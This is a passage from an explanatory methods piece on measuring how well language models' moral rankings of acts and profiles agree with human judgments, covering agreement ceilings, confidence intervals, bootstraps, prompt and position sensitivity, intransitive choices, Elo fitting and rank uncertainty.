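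Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model and the native speakers rarely disagree about which response is better, and the 20 reversals support this. They also say that the model and the native speaker lean the same way in the 47 one-sided ties. The data can't establish this when the native speaker called the tie, because answering "tie" doesn't indicate a direction.

Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. With three answers used about equally often, chance agreement is one third, so 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.65. With two answers used equally often, chance agreement is one half, and the same 77% gives a kappa of only 0.54. Yoon and colleagues describe their kappas as "substantial" agreement, which they define as 0.61 to 0.80. No ranking could reach that range on the ten moral contrasts, where the ceiling limits kappa to 0.54.

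When a study forbids ties, people who see no difference still have to pick someone. A vote of 14 to 11 could come from 25 people with firm, conflicting views, or from 3 people who prefer one profile and 22 who are indifferent and split evenly. The ceiling on agreement is 56% in both cases, but only the first involves moral disagreement. Researchers can tell the two apart by also asking participants how sure they are, or by offering a tie to a separate group.

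### Which figures to report together

For the ten contrasts, the main figures are as follows. Kappa and alpha assume that each side holds the model winner equally often.

| Measure | Strength | Extremity | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 91.2% | 62.4% | 76.8% |
| Agreement ceiling | 91.2% | 62.4% | 76.8% |
| Majorities matched | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreement between two people | 83.6% | 51.7% | 67.7% |
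| Cohen's kappa, model and people | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, people only | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

A report should give the agreement rate and the ceiling together, separately for each kind of contrast. Seeing only the extremity agreement rate of 62.4% may lead readers to blame the models for a split among the participants, while seeing only "five of five majorities" may leave them unaware of that split. Agreement between two people, or alpha, shows whether the participants agreed enough for a match with the majority to mean much. Kappa adds little in a forced choice with balanced sides, since it only rescales the agreement rate, but it is more useful when one answer is much more common than the other.

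The vote count for every contrast is more useful than any of these summaries, because readers can use it to calculate the agreement rate, the ceiling and the agreement between two people. The alternative annotator test also requires each person's answers, and Calderon and colleagues urge researchers to publish them, along with who the annotators were and what instructions they received. For kappa and alpha, readers also need to know which item appeared on which side and how the researchers handled ties. None of these measures uses the distance between two items in the ranking, so a test of the full order also needs rank correlations or predicted vote shares.

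## How uncertain is an agreement figure?

Zhang and colleagues would have gotten somewhat different votes if they had recruited a different 25 people or chosen a different ten contrasts. A confidence interval shows how much a figure might vary, but only from the sources of variation that the researcher includes in the calculation.

### One contrast

On one of the extremity contrasts, which set a heroic act and a small wrong against two small good deeds, 15 of 25 people chose the model winner. That is 60% of this sample. The Wilson interval contains every population share that would make such a result unsurprising. If a share $\pi$ of the population prefers the model winner, samples of $n$ people vary around $\pi$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)/n}$. The interval keeps each $\pi$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ of those standard deviations from the observed share $p$, which gives

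$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 15 of 25, the interval is (0.677 ± 0.207) / 1.154, or 40.7% to 76.6%. The vote is therefore consistent with three quarters of the population agreeing with the models, but also with almost 60% disagreeing.

The simpler textbook interval, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives a similar result here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For the strength contrast, where 24 of 25 people agreed with the models, it runs from 88% to an impossible 104%. The Wilson interval runs from 80.5% to 99.3%.

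The Wilson intervals for all five strength contrasts are well above 50%. Among the extremity contrasts, only the one with an 18 to 7 vote has an interval entirely above 50%, and its lower bound is 52.4%.

### Five answers from each person

Across the five extremity contrasts, people chose the model winner 78 times out of 125. The Wilson formula with n = 125 gives an interval of about 54% to 70%, which excludes an even split. But the formula assumes the 125 answers are independent, and they came from 25 people who each answered five times. Someone who thinks a rescue outweighs any small wrong will pick the rescuer every time, so their fifth answer adds little information to the first four.

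The strength contrasts show how much an agreement rate can depend on a few people. Only 11 of those 125 answers went against the models. Zhang and colleagues report that 19 participants sided with the models on all five contrasts and 23 did so on at least three, so the other two gave six or seven of the 11 opposing answers. If two people who always sided with the models had replaced them, the agreement rate would have been about 96% instead of 91%.

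The cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole people:

1. Write each participant's five answers on one card, which makes 25 cards.
2. Draw a card at random, note its answers and put it back. Do this 25 times. Some people will come up two or three times, and on average nine won't come up at all.
3. Calculate the agreement rate from the 125 answers on the drawn cards.
4. Repeat the draw many times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

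Zhang and colleagues repeated the draw 100,000 times and got a range of 48.8% to 76.0%, which includes an even split. Because each person's answers stay together on one card, the method preserves any consistency in them without the researcher having to estimate it.

Repeated answers carry less information than independent ones, and the two intervals also show how much less. The bootstrap interval extends 13.6 points to either side of 62.4%, while independent answers would give about 8.5 points. Variance is proportional to the square of the width, so the variance is (13.6/8.5)², or about 2.6, times as large. This ratio is the design effect. Dividing 125 by it shows that the 125 choices carry about as much information as 49 independent ones.

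A short derivation explains where the 2.6 comes from. Suppose each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two answers from the same person have correlation $\rho$. The average of one person's $m$ answers then has variance

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right],$$

and the last bracket is the design effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula for human preference judgments. With five answers each, a design effect of 2.6 implies a correlation of about 0.4. If everyone had given the same answer five times, the design effect would be 5 and the 125 choices would be worth only 25.

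The correlation also helps show whether the divided votes reflect disagreement or indifference. If most participants had no preference and picked at random, their answers would be nearly unrelated and the design effect would be close to 1. The design effect is 2.6, which suggests that many participants leaned consistently toward or away from the rescuer. This may not reflect a general attitude to heroism, though. The five contrasts require ten small good deeds but the study has only five, so some are reused, and a strong opinion about one deed could affect several answers.

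Collecting several answers from each person also makes the count of majorities weaker evidence. If the population were evenly split and the votes were unrelated, all five majorities would favor the model winner about 3% of the time (1 in 32). With a correlation of 0.4 between a person's answers, the chance rises to roughly 13%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on larger datasets. They simulated two models, one answering as the human raters did and the other with 30% of its answers altered at random, and tested whether they could detect the difference from the ratings. In one dataset, 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy (the chance of a gap at least that large between equally good models)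 was 0.045 when the simulation kept each rater's answers together and 0.019 when it drew new raters for every conversation. In another dataset, people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed to detect the difference from 500 to 2,500.

### Other people or other contrasts

Every draw in the cluster bootstrap uses the same five contrasts, so the interval of 48.8% to 76.0% shows how the agreement rate might vary with different participants, but not with different questions. With ten thousand participants, the interval would be very narrow, but another five contrasts could still give a very different agreement rate.

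Language researchers face this problem when they test people on a few words and then draw conclusions about nouns or verbs in general. The psychologist Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, but an analysis that ignores differences among words supports only the first. Similarly, the bootstrap interval supports a claim only about five particular rescuers, not about heroic people with small faults in general.

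Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the participants or only the items as a sample reported an effect at least ten times as often as they should have. Westfall and colleagues found that ignoring variation among items causes more overconfidence as participants are added. In their simulations with moderate item variation, accounting for it reduced the apparent strength of an effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items.

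The remedy is to treat both the people and the contrasts as samples. Score an answer 1 if it matches the model winner and 0 if it doesn't. A crossed random-effects model, as Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, sets it out, describes the answer of person $i$ to contrast $j$ as

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall agreement rate, $a_i$ is how far this person tends to side with the models more or less than others do, and $b_j$ is how far this contrast attracts more or less agreement than others. The remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ includes this person's particular reaction to this contrast. If $P$ people give equal numbers of answers, spread equally over $C$ contrasts and making $N$ answers in all, the variance of the observed agreement rate is

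$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}.$$

Resampling people captures the first and last terms and misses the middle one, which shrinks only when the study includes more contrasts.

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap covers all three terms by drawing people and contrasts separately, both with replacement. If one person is drawn twice and one contrast three times, that person's answer to that contrast counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains. No bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for this kind of data, and this one tends to make the interval a little too wide, especially when each person answers only a few questions. For the extremity contrasts, the published votes and interval imply a range of roughly 47% to 78%.

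That interval is only slightly wider than 48.8% to 76.0%, because the five vote shares happened to be close together. They ranged from 56% to 72%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, while the $\varepsilon$ term alone should produce about 7.5. The best estimate of the real variation among contrasts is therefore zero, but five numbers are far too few to estimate a variance well. A rough 95% interval for the standard deviation among contrasts runs from 0 to about 16 points, and at 16 points the choice of contrasts would add as much uncertainty as the choice of people.

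Random-effects methods also assume a random sample, but these contrasts were picked by hand. Even a random draw from the 200 possible extremity contrasts could only show how people judge combinations of the same 15 acts. A claim about heroism in general needs other rescues and other small wrongs. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new items as well as new participants, and often more items than the original did.

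### Ten models with nearly the same ratings

The ten models favored the same profile in every contrast, so each gets the same score against the same 250 human choices. Their scores therefore amount to one comparison with human judgment, not ten separate confirmations that the ranking matches it.

The ten models' judgments of which profile is better are also far from independent. The mean correlation between their profile ratings is 0.94, so by the design-effect formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.94), the ten models would provide about as much information as 1.06 independent ones.

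This rough analogy probably overstates the problem, because much of the correlation comes from easy cases where any sensible rater would agree, such as rating a rescuer above a judge who takes bribes. For the extremity premium, a better figure is the correlation left after removing what each model's own ratings of the single acts predict. Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 0.565, at which the ten models count as about 1.6 independent models, and even a thousand would count as fewer than two. Some of the remaining correlation may come from the test itself, because every model judged the same pairs of profiles in the same order, with the same profile listed first.

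The models' unanimity is better evidence for a claim about models, that the premium isn't specific to one company's product. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model from Meta, also supports that claim. Its ratings correlate less closely with the others' (a mean of 0.77), but it still has a premium of 38 points. For measuring agreement with people, an eleventh contrast would help more than an eleventh model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends that model comparisons base their conclusions on the sample of items and not on the small number of models tested.

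### An interval that includes 50%

Zhang and colleagues write that agreement on the extremity contrasts "does not differ reliably from an even split". This is correct, but readers could easily take it to mean that people are evenly split. The best single estimate is 62.4%, and the interval of 48.8% to 76.0% includes both 50% and 75%. The study had too few participants to distinguish an even split from a three-to-one majority.

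To show that people are close to evenly split, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as close, say 45% to 55%, and then get an interval entirely inside that range. With the same five contrasts and the same consistency within people, this would take about 200 participants if the result were exactly 50%, and many more if it were 52%.

### More people or more contrasts?

The variance formula can also help to plan a better study. On the extremity contrasts, a single answer has a variance of about 0.232. With a correlation of 0.4, about 0.093 of that comes from lasting differences between people and 0.139 is left over. The variation among contrasts has to be assumed. A standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 0.01, falls inside the range of 0 to 16 that the data allow. These values give the following margins:

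| People | Answers per person | Different contrasts | Total answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 125 | ±16 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | ±9 points |
| 25 | 200 | 200 | 5,000 | ±12 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 5 | 100 | 1,000 | ±5 points |

The margins for five contrasts are somewhat optimistic, since a variance estimated from so few contrasts calls for a multiplier larger than 1.96.

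Adding people without adding contrasts soon stops helping, because five contrasts leave a margin of almost 9 points however many people answer them. Asking the same 25 people about every possible contrast still leaves a margin of 12 points from the differences between people alone. The design in the last row has the smallest margin and uses a fifth of the answers. Each participant answers five contrasts drawn from a pool of 100, so different people see different questions. Westfall and colleagues recommend this approach for the same reason. They note that if every participant gets an entirely separate set of items, the standard analysis that treats only people as a sample becomes correct.

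Suppose the true agreement rate is 62.4% and a researcher wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%. The standard error must then be no more than about 4.4 points. If everyone answers the same five contrasts, variation among contrasts alone contributes 4.5 points, so no number of participants would be enough. With a pool of 100 contrasts, about 65 people answering five each would be enough, or 325 answers in total.

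Sample-size rules of thumb from other fields don't carry over well. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 participants responding to 40 items. Under the assumptions used here, 40 people answering the same 40 moral contrasts would leave a margin of ±10 points, because people differ so consistently on these choices that 40 participants are too few.

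Spreading the answers over many contrasts leaves few answers for each one. In the last row of the table, each contrast gets only ten, too few for a useful vote count. Such small samples would also inflate the agreement ceiling, since an evenly split population produces an average majority of 62% in samples of ten. If the same 200 people answered five contrasts each from a pool of 25, every contrast would get 40 answers. The margin would rise to about ±6 points, but the average majority from an evenly split population would fall to 56%.

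## Is the model's own ranking stable enough to compare with people?

The intervals in the previous section account for variation in participants and contrasts, but they treat the model's winner as fixed, even though the model's ranking also has errors. If relabeling the options or sampling different acts would have changed the winner, neither a match nor a mismatch with people shows much about the model's priorities.

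### Labels and positions

In 2024 Takemoto asked language models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. He took the dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that had asked the public to make such choices. He concluded that most of the models, like people, favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's experiment on 50,000 dilemmas with Llama-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model. With the original labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2", they got nearly the same preferences. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed. The model either declined to choose or picked (B), whatever the option contained.

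A model that always picks (B) should show no preference. The apparent preferences came from how Takemoto's program built the dilemmas. Choosing Case 1 meant sparing pets over humans 6,278 times and humans over pets only 2,039 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor pets three times out of four.

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and gave the new dilemmas to four models in 16 versions of the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B was the steadiest, but even small changes altered many of its answers:

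| Change to the original prompt | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Labels "(A)" and "(B)" | 19.8% |
| Other scenario first | 19.3% |
| "Case 2" listed before "Case 1" | 36.7% |
| Double bars between sections | 10.9% |
| Which case is better "for you" | 13.9% |

Some of these changes may be ordinary randomness, since the model sampled its answers and the comparison has no rerun of the original prompt.

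The instability was greatest where the model had little preference. For dilemmas that differed in only one respect, Oh and Demberg compared the original answer with the answers to two altered prompts and counted how often the three did not all match. The average was 16% for humans or pets, 22% for more or fewer lives, and 70% for men or women. Random guessing would give 75%, because three coin flips all match only a quarter of the time. When one option killed nobody, the same model chose it 99% of the time with the "Case" labels.

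Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but position still affects newer ones. In the Moral Composition Arena, Zhang and colleagues listed each pair of acts in random order, so a model that ignored position should pick the first act half the time, give or take 2.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 59.2% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 44.7%. Choosing the first act regardless of content in 18% of the pairs would produce Claude's figure.

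The effect was smaller for profiles, where Claude chose the first option 54.7% of the time. But each pair of profiles appeared in only one order, and some profiles came first in 13 of their 15 contrasts while others came first in only 2. At Claude's rate, that difference adds about one win, and turning one loss into a win adds 32 Elo points, which could easily change the order of two profiles. The effect matters less for averages such as the extremity premium, because the levels and moral concerns each came first about equally often.

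### Context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task around the question rather than the question's wording. They had five models make forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any task. Each model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, a change of context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 tests (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. Researchers who test only paraphrases may therefore conclude that a ranking is stable and miss the larger effect of context.

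A second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*, including deaths averted, sums of money and nuclear war. The overall order hardly changed between contexts, with an average Spearman's correlation of 0.96 (1 means the rankings are identical). Yet 61% of outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. Among outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and for one model, Qwen3-30B, it fell to 0.42 between two of the contexts. The overall correlation is high partly because the list mixes very good outcomes with very bad ones, and a change of context is unlikely to put nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

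Trhlik and colleagues also used the ratio of two outcomes' ratings as an exchange rate. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the effect of context, since the highest and lowest of five noisy estimates would differ even if context had no effect. The ratios also depend on the scale's zero point, which the team set at "no change", so they become very unstable for outcomes rated close to that. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their ten-to-one rate from the point where two fitted curves meet, so the factor of 2.47 does not directly apply to it, but rates of that kind are also sensitive to small shifts in the ratings.

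Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its ranking of two outcomes between contexts, a change that doesn't depend on ratios. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

People might also answer differently in a Reddit post than in a school essay, and this study tested only models. A fair comparison gives people and models the same task, and its result applies to that task. Asking without a task doesn't avoid the problem, because the models' rankings without a task differed more from the rest than those from any other context except Reddit.

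The Moral Composition Arena used one wording and no surrounding task. Zhang and colleagues tested the models only in English, but gave their human questionnaire in Chinese and English. They also queried the models under general names such as "gpt-5.2" without recording which version answered. The ranking therefore applies to whichever versions were behind those names in May 2026, and providers may have changed them since.

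### Choices that no single order explains

A model's answers can also fail to fit any one ranking, even when the prompt stays the same. In the invented example from the first section, the sandwich beat the bill 67% of the time and the bill beat the rule 75% of the time, but the sandwich beat the rule only 50% of the time. This is not a cycle, but it breaks a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, and both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are at least one half, the condition requires

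$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

The sandwich should have beaten the rule at least 75% of the time, so it fell 25 points short. The condition holds whenever each item has one position on a scale and a larger gap always means a higher chance that the higher item wins. The gap between $i$ and $k$ is then the sum of the other two gaps, so it can't be smaller than either.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models. The models compared pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing which person a runaway car should hit, which joke is funnier, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, and the models answered each version more than once.

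Any finite set of answers will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, the team fitted a curve that predicts how likely one item is to beat another from the gap between their average win rates, with a probability that never falls as the gap grows. They used this curve to generate 1,000 artificial sets of answers that could differ from a single ranking only by chance. The real models' average shortfall was nearly always larger than chance could plausibly explain, even when the team held the wording and order fixed. On the car dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 points for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B.

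Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single order with independent noise can produce these choices. That conclusion is too strong if some items can have more noise than others, as the Thurstone formula given earlier allows. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5, the first item beats the second 76% of the time and the second beats the third 58% of the time. But the first beats the third only 65% of the time, which breaks the condition even though there is only one order. Unequal noise can't produce a cycle, however, because the item with the higher mean still wins more than half the time. At least one of the reported failures is a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

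Labels could also explain part of the shortfall. The published procedure gave each pair of items two random letters as labels and kept them for every prompt. If a model prefers some letters to others, it will favor one item in that pair every time, and holding the wording and order fixed doesn't remove this bias. The team did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

Their own explanation is that a model holds several orders and answers from a different one each time. Suppose it uses each of these equally often:

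| Order | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

The orders ABC, BCA and CAB are each consistent, but across all three, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Voters with these orders would produce the same cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox.

Chawla and colleagues turn this idea into a mixture model. The language model uses order $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Within that order it flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry strengths $\lambda_{ik}$, so the overall chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

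$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\frac{\lambda_{ik}}{\lambda_{ik}+\lambda_{jk}}\right].$$

A mixture of several rankings has many more parameters than a single ranking, so it will fit the same data better even if the extra rankings mean nothing. To guard against this, the team divided the pairs at random into five groups, fitted the mixture to four of them and predicted the answers in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. This is also evidence that labels aren't the whole explanation, because a preference for random letters on one pair wouldn't help to predict another.

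The extra orders may not reflect different moral outlooks. The mixture also found several orders in some models' judgments of city size, where there is a right answer. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orders put Denver near the top of the 50 cities, while its main order put Denver 41st, which looks more like an error about Denver's size than a second point of view. The mixture needed only one order for Google's Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, but the model still broke the condition by about 3 points more than chance allows, so the mixture does not explain its inconsistency.

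If a model switches between several orders, a single fitted ranking may not match any of them. Chawla and colleagues found several orders in human choices too. A comparison with people should then use the model's choice probabilities on each pair as well as the ranking. The Moral Composition Arena can't provide those probabilities for profiles, because each model judged each pair of profiles only once.

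### How Elo affects the ranking

Even with perfectly consistent answers, the fitting method affects the result. Elo updates ratings after each comparison, so the order of comparisons affects the scores. If two acts start at 1000 and each beats the other once, the later winner ends about 3 points ahead because it beat an opponent whose rating had just risen.

The multiplier in the update, called K, has a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues set it at 32. For an act whose opponents are average and not too different in strength, the share of the distance from 1000 to its settled rating that it covers after $n$ contrasts is about

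$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K \ln 10}{1600}\right)^n.$$

Each act and profile had about 15 contrasts. After that many, an act whose true lead is 100 points will have gained about 30 points with a K of 16, 51 with a K of 32, and 77 with a K of 64. The earlier statement that a 35-point premium means winning 55% of the time therefore assumes that the ratings had settled. If they had moved only halfway to their final values, the premium would mean winning about 60% of the time.

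Acts that win every contrast are also hard to rate. Against average opponents, 15 straight wins raise an act's Elo rating to about 1179 with a K of 32 and to 1103 with a K of 16, while Bradley-Terry gives no finite rating. A rating of 1179 implies that the act beats an average one 74% of the time, although it has never lost. Of the 200 pairings of a model with one of the 20 acts used in profiles, 24 had only wins or only losses, mostly for acts at +2 or −2. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the profiles containing those acts, the extremity premium rose from 35.0 to 42.6 points.

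Choosing pairs as the test goes along can also exaggerate the differences between acts. In the single-act stage, the first 515 contrasts for each model were random. After that, the program favored acts with similar ratings, and it always paired acts from different moral concerns. Close contrasts are informative, but matching by rating can preserve early luck. If a model answered at random, every act's true rating would be 1000. An act that reached 1050 by luck would lose about 2 points per contrast, on average, against random opponents, but none against equally lucky acts at 1050. After 15 contrasts, the ratings would have a standard deviation of about 46 points with random opponents and 62 with perfectly matched ones, so matching would make the acts look a third further apart, although they don't differ. The effect should be weaker for a model with real preferences, because its ratings would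 mostly reflect those preferences rather than luck.

Zhang and colleagues checked their procedure with the artificial judge described earlier, which always chose the profile whose acts had the higher total. Its profile ratings rose by an average of 0.973 points for each point in the total, compared with 0.862 for the real models. When the act values came from individual models' ratings, the artificial judge's slope ranged from 0.891 to 1.049.

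This check can't show how much a model discounts the sum. A judge that halved every total would make the same choices and get the same slope of 0.973, because only the order of the totals affects its choices. A model that added perfectly would get a lower slope if it answered less consistently about profiles than about single acts. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their corrected slopes describe the Elo scales rather than estimate how the models combine acts internally.

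A slope near 1 also doesn't mean that each item has the right rank. A researcher could test how the order of the choices affects the ranks by replaying the stored choices in many random orders. Zhang and colleagues resampled the choices to get their interval of 24.5 to 43.0 for the premium, but they kept the original order.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A ranking looks exact even when the ratings behind it are not. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, show that with enough comparisons the errors in Bradley-Terry ratings are approximately normal, which makes it possible to give a confidence interval for a single item's rank. Their approximation implies that the standard error of item $i$'s rating is about

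$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}}$$

in Elo points, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ meets $j$. Close contrasts add the most to the sum and one-sided ones add little.

For an item with 15 evenly matched contrasts, the standard error is 90 points and the 95% margin is ±176. Narrowing the margin to ±20 would take about 1,160 contrasts per item. These figures assume that choices are as random as the Bradley-Terry model implies. A language model with firmer preferences would produce more widely spread scores, so the same margin would cover fewer ranks.

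Rising (2021), in *Uncertainty in Ranking*, explains how to get from intervals for ratings to the possible rankings. If one item's whole interval lies above another's, their order is settled. If the intervals overlap, either order is possible. In this invented example, every rating has a margin of ±90 points:

| Act | Rating | Interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued two people from a burning car | 1200 | 1110 to 1290 | 1 to 2 |
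| Judged honestly despite death threats | 1120 | 1030 to 1210 | 1 to 4 |
| Gave away a spare sandwich | 1010 | 920 to 1100 | 2 to 5 |
| Enforced a rule | 980 | 890 to 1070 | 2 to 5 |
| Had drinks during work hours | 860 | 770 to 950 | 3 to 5 |

The rescue certainly ranks above the last three acts, and the honest judge above the drinker, but the rest of the order is uncertain. Of the 120 ways to order five acts, 18 remain possible. Rising uses this share, here 15%, to measure a ranking's uncertainty.

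The method requires all the intervals to be right at once. With five separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%, so a researcher would use 99% intervals. The method is also cautious, because two overlapping intervals don't prove that two items are tied. The honest judge and the rule-enforcer are 140 points apart. If their errors are unrelated, the margin for the difference is 127 points, so a direct test of that pair would separate them.

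These intervals change what counts as disagreement between people and the model. If people placed the sandwich above the honest judge, they would contradict the printed ranking but not the evidence behind it. Placing the drinker above the rescuer would contradict the evidence as well as the ranking.

### Which acts are in the test

More answers per act would narrow these intervals but wouldn't make a ranking of moral concerns stable, because that also depends on which acts represent each concern. Zhang and colleagues ranked the five concerns by the average rating of all 229 acts, and again using only the 20 acts from which they built the profiles. The average ranks across the ten models, where 1 is the highest, were as follows:

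| Concern | All 229 acts | The 20 acts in profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.30 | 4.60 |
| Loyalty | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Fairness | 2.70 | 3.30 |
| Care | 3.70 | 1.00 |
| Sanctity | 5.00 | 3.10 |

Authority fell from near the top to near the bottom, and care rose to first place in every model, although each act kept the same rating.

A concern's average depends on how good or bad its acts happen to be. The worst authority act in the smaller set is a member of the clergy sexually abusing children over several years, while the worst care act is someone throwing their cat across a room. Both have the label −2, but a model can rate the first far lower without giving authority any less weight. Rating an abuse of religious authority very low could even show that the model gives authority substantial weight. The team drew each of the 20 acts at random from between 2 and 32 acts with the same concern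 and level, so another draw could have produced yet another order.

To support a claim that a model "puts authority first", a researcher needs to define a population of acts and sample fairly from it. Comparing concerns also requires acts that are equally serious by some measure other than the model's ratings, such as human ratings on a scale with more than five levels. If people and a model rate different acts, their rankings of the concerns could disagree even if they would give every act the same rating.

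### Does averaging solve the problem?

Researchers can reply that a single answer may be unreliable while an average over many prompts is not. For position effects this is often correct. Suppose a model follows position in a share $b$ of its answers and otherwise prefers item $i$ with probability $c$. If each item comes first equally often, $i$ wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-b)\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

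With $b$ at 0.4 and $c$ at 0.9, that is 74%. Position makes the preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it, and with enough answers the ranking stays the same. This helps explain how Gemma-3-4B, in the readability test described earlier, could contradict itself on most pairs when the options were swapped and still produce a ranking fairly close to the teachers'.

The low consistency that Oh and Demberg report is also weaker evidence of an unstable ranking than it seems. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in only 12.6% of dilemmas. But if each prompt independently had an 88% chance of producing the model's usual answer, all 16 answers would agree only about 13% of the time, and the majority answer would still almost always be the usual one.

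Averaging over prompts works when the disturbances cancel out and the model still shows a preference. Llama-2-7B-chat almost always chose (B), so if each scenario appeared equally often under each label, every pair would come out near 50% and the results would give no ranking. A majority vote over many prompts also won't remove a position effect if the same item comes first in all of them.

An average over contexts depends on which contexts the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. An average over news articles and school essays may not describe a model that mostly helps people write Reddit posts. The choice of contexts hardly matters for the broad order of outcomes, which stayed nearly the same across contexts, but it does matter for exchange rates and for the order of similar outcomes. If a model switches between several orders, averaging gives its overall tendency, which may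 differ from the order behind any one answer. Adding more prompts also won't correct for an unrepresentative choice of acts.

A researcher can test whether an average is stable enough by splitting the prompts at random into two halves, fitting a ranking to each and comparing the two. The rankings should agree on the items that matter for the claim, since a high correlation over a wide range of acts can hide large changes among similar ones. The comparison also gives the reliability figure needed to correct the model's correlation with people for noise.

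Zhang and colleagues averaged over models instead of prompts, which reduces the effect of chance in any one model's answers. But all ten models followed the same schedule of contrasts, so any advantage a profile got from easy opponents or a late win could appear in all ten sets of ratings, and averaging would not remove it.

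## How would one test the whole ranking?

If a model's ranking is stable enough to compare with human judgments, a researcher can test the whole ranking in two main ways. One is to draw pairs of items at random and count how often the ranking agrees with the human majority. The other is to build a separate human ranking of the same items and correlate the two. A stricter test is whether the rating gap between two items predicts how many people choose the higher-rated one.

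### Random pairs

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. If neither ranking has ties and they agree on a proportion $p$ of pairs, they disagree on the other $1-p$, so

$$\tau = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

In the earlier ten-item example, people and the model ordered 33 of 45 pairs the same way, which gives a tau of 0.47. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 when half the pairs agree, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

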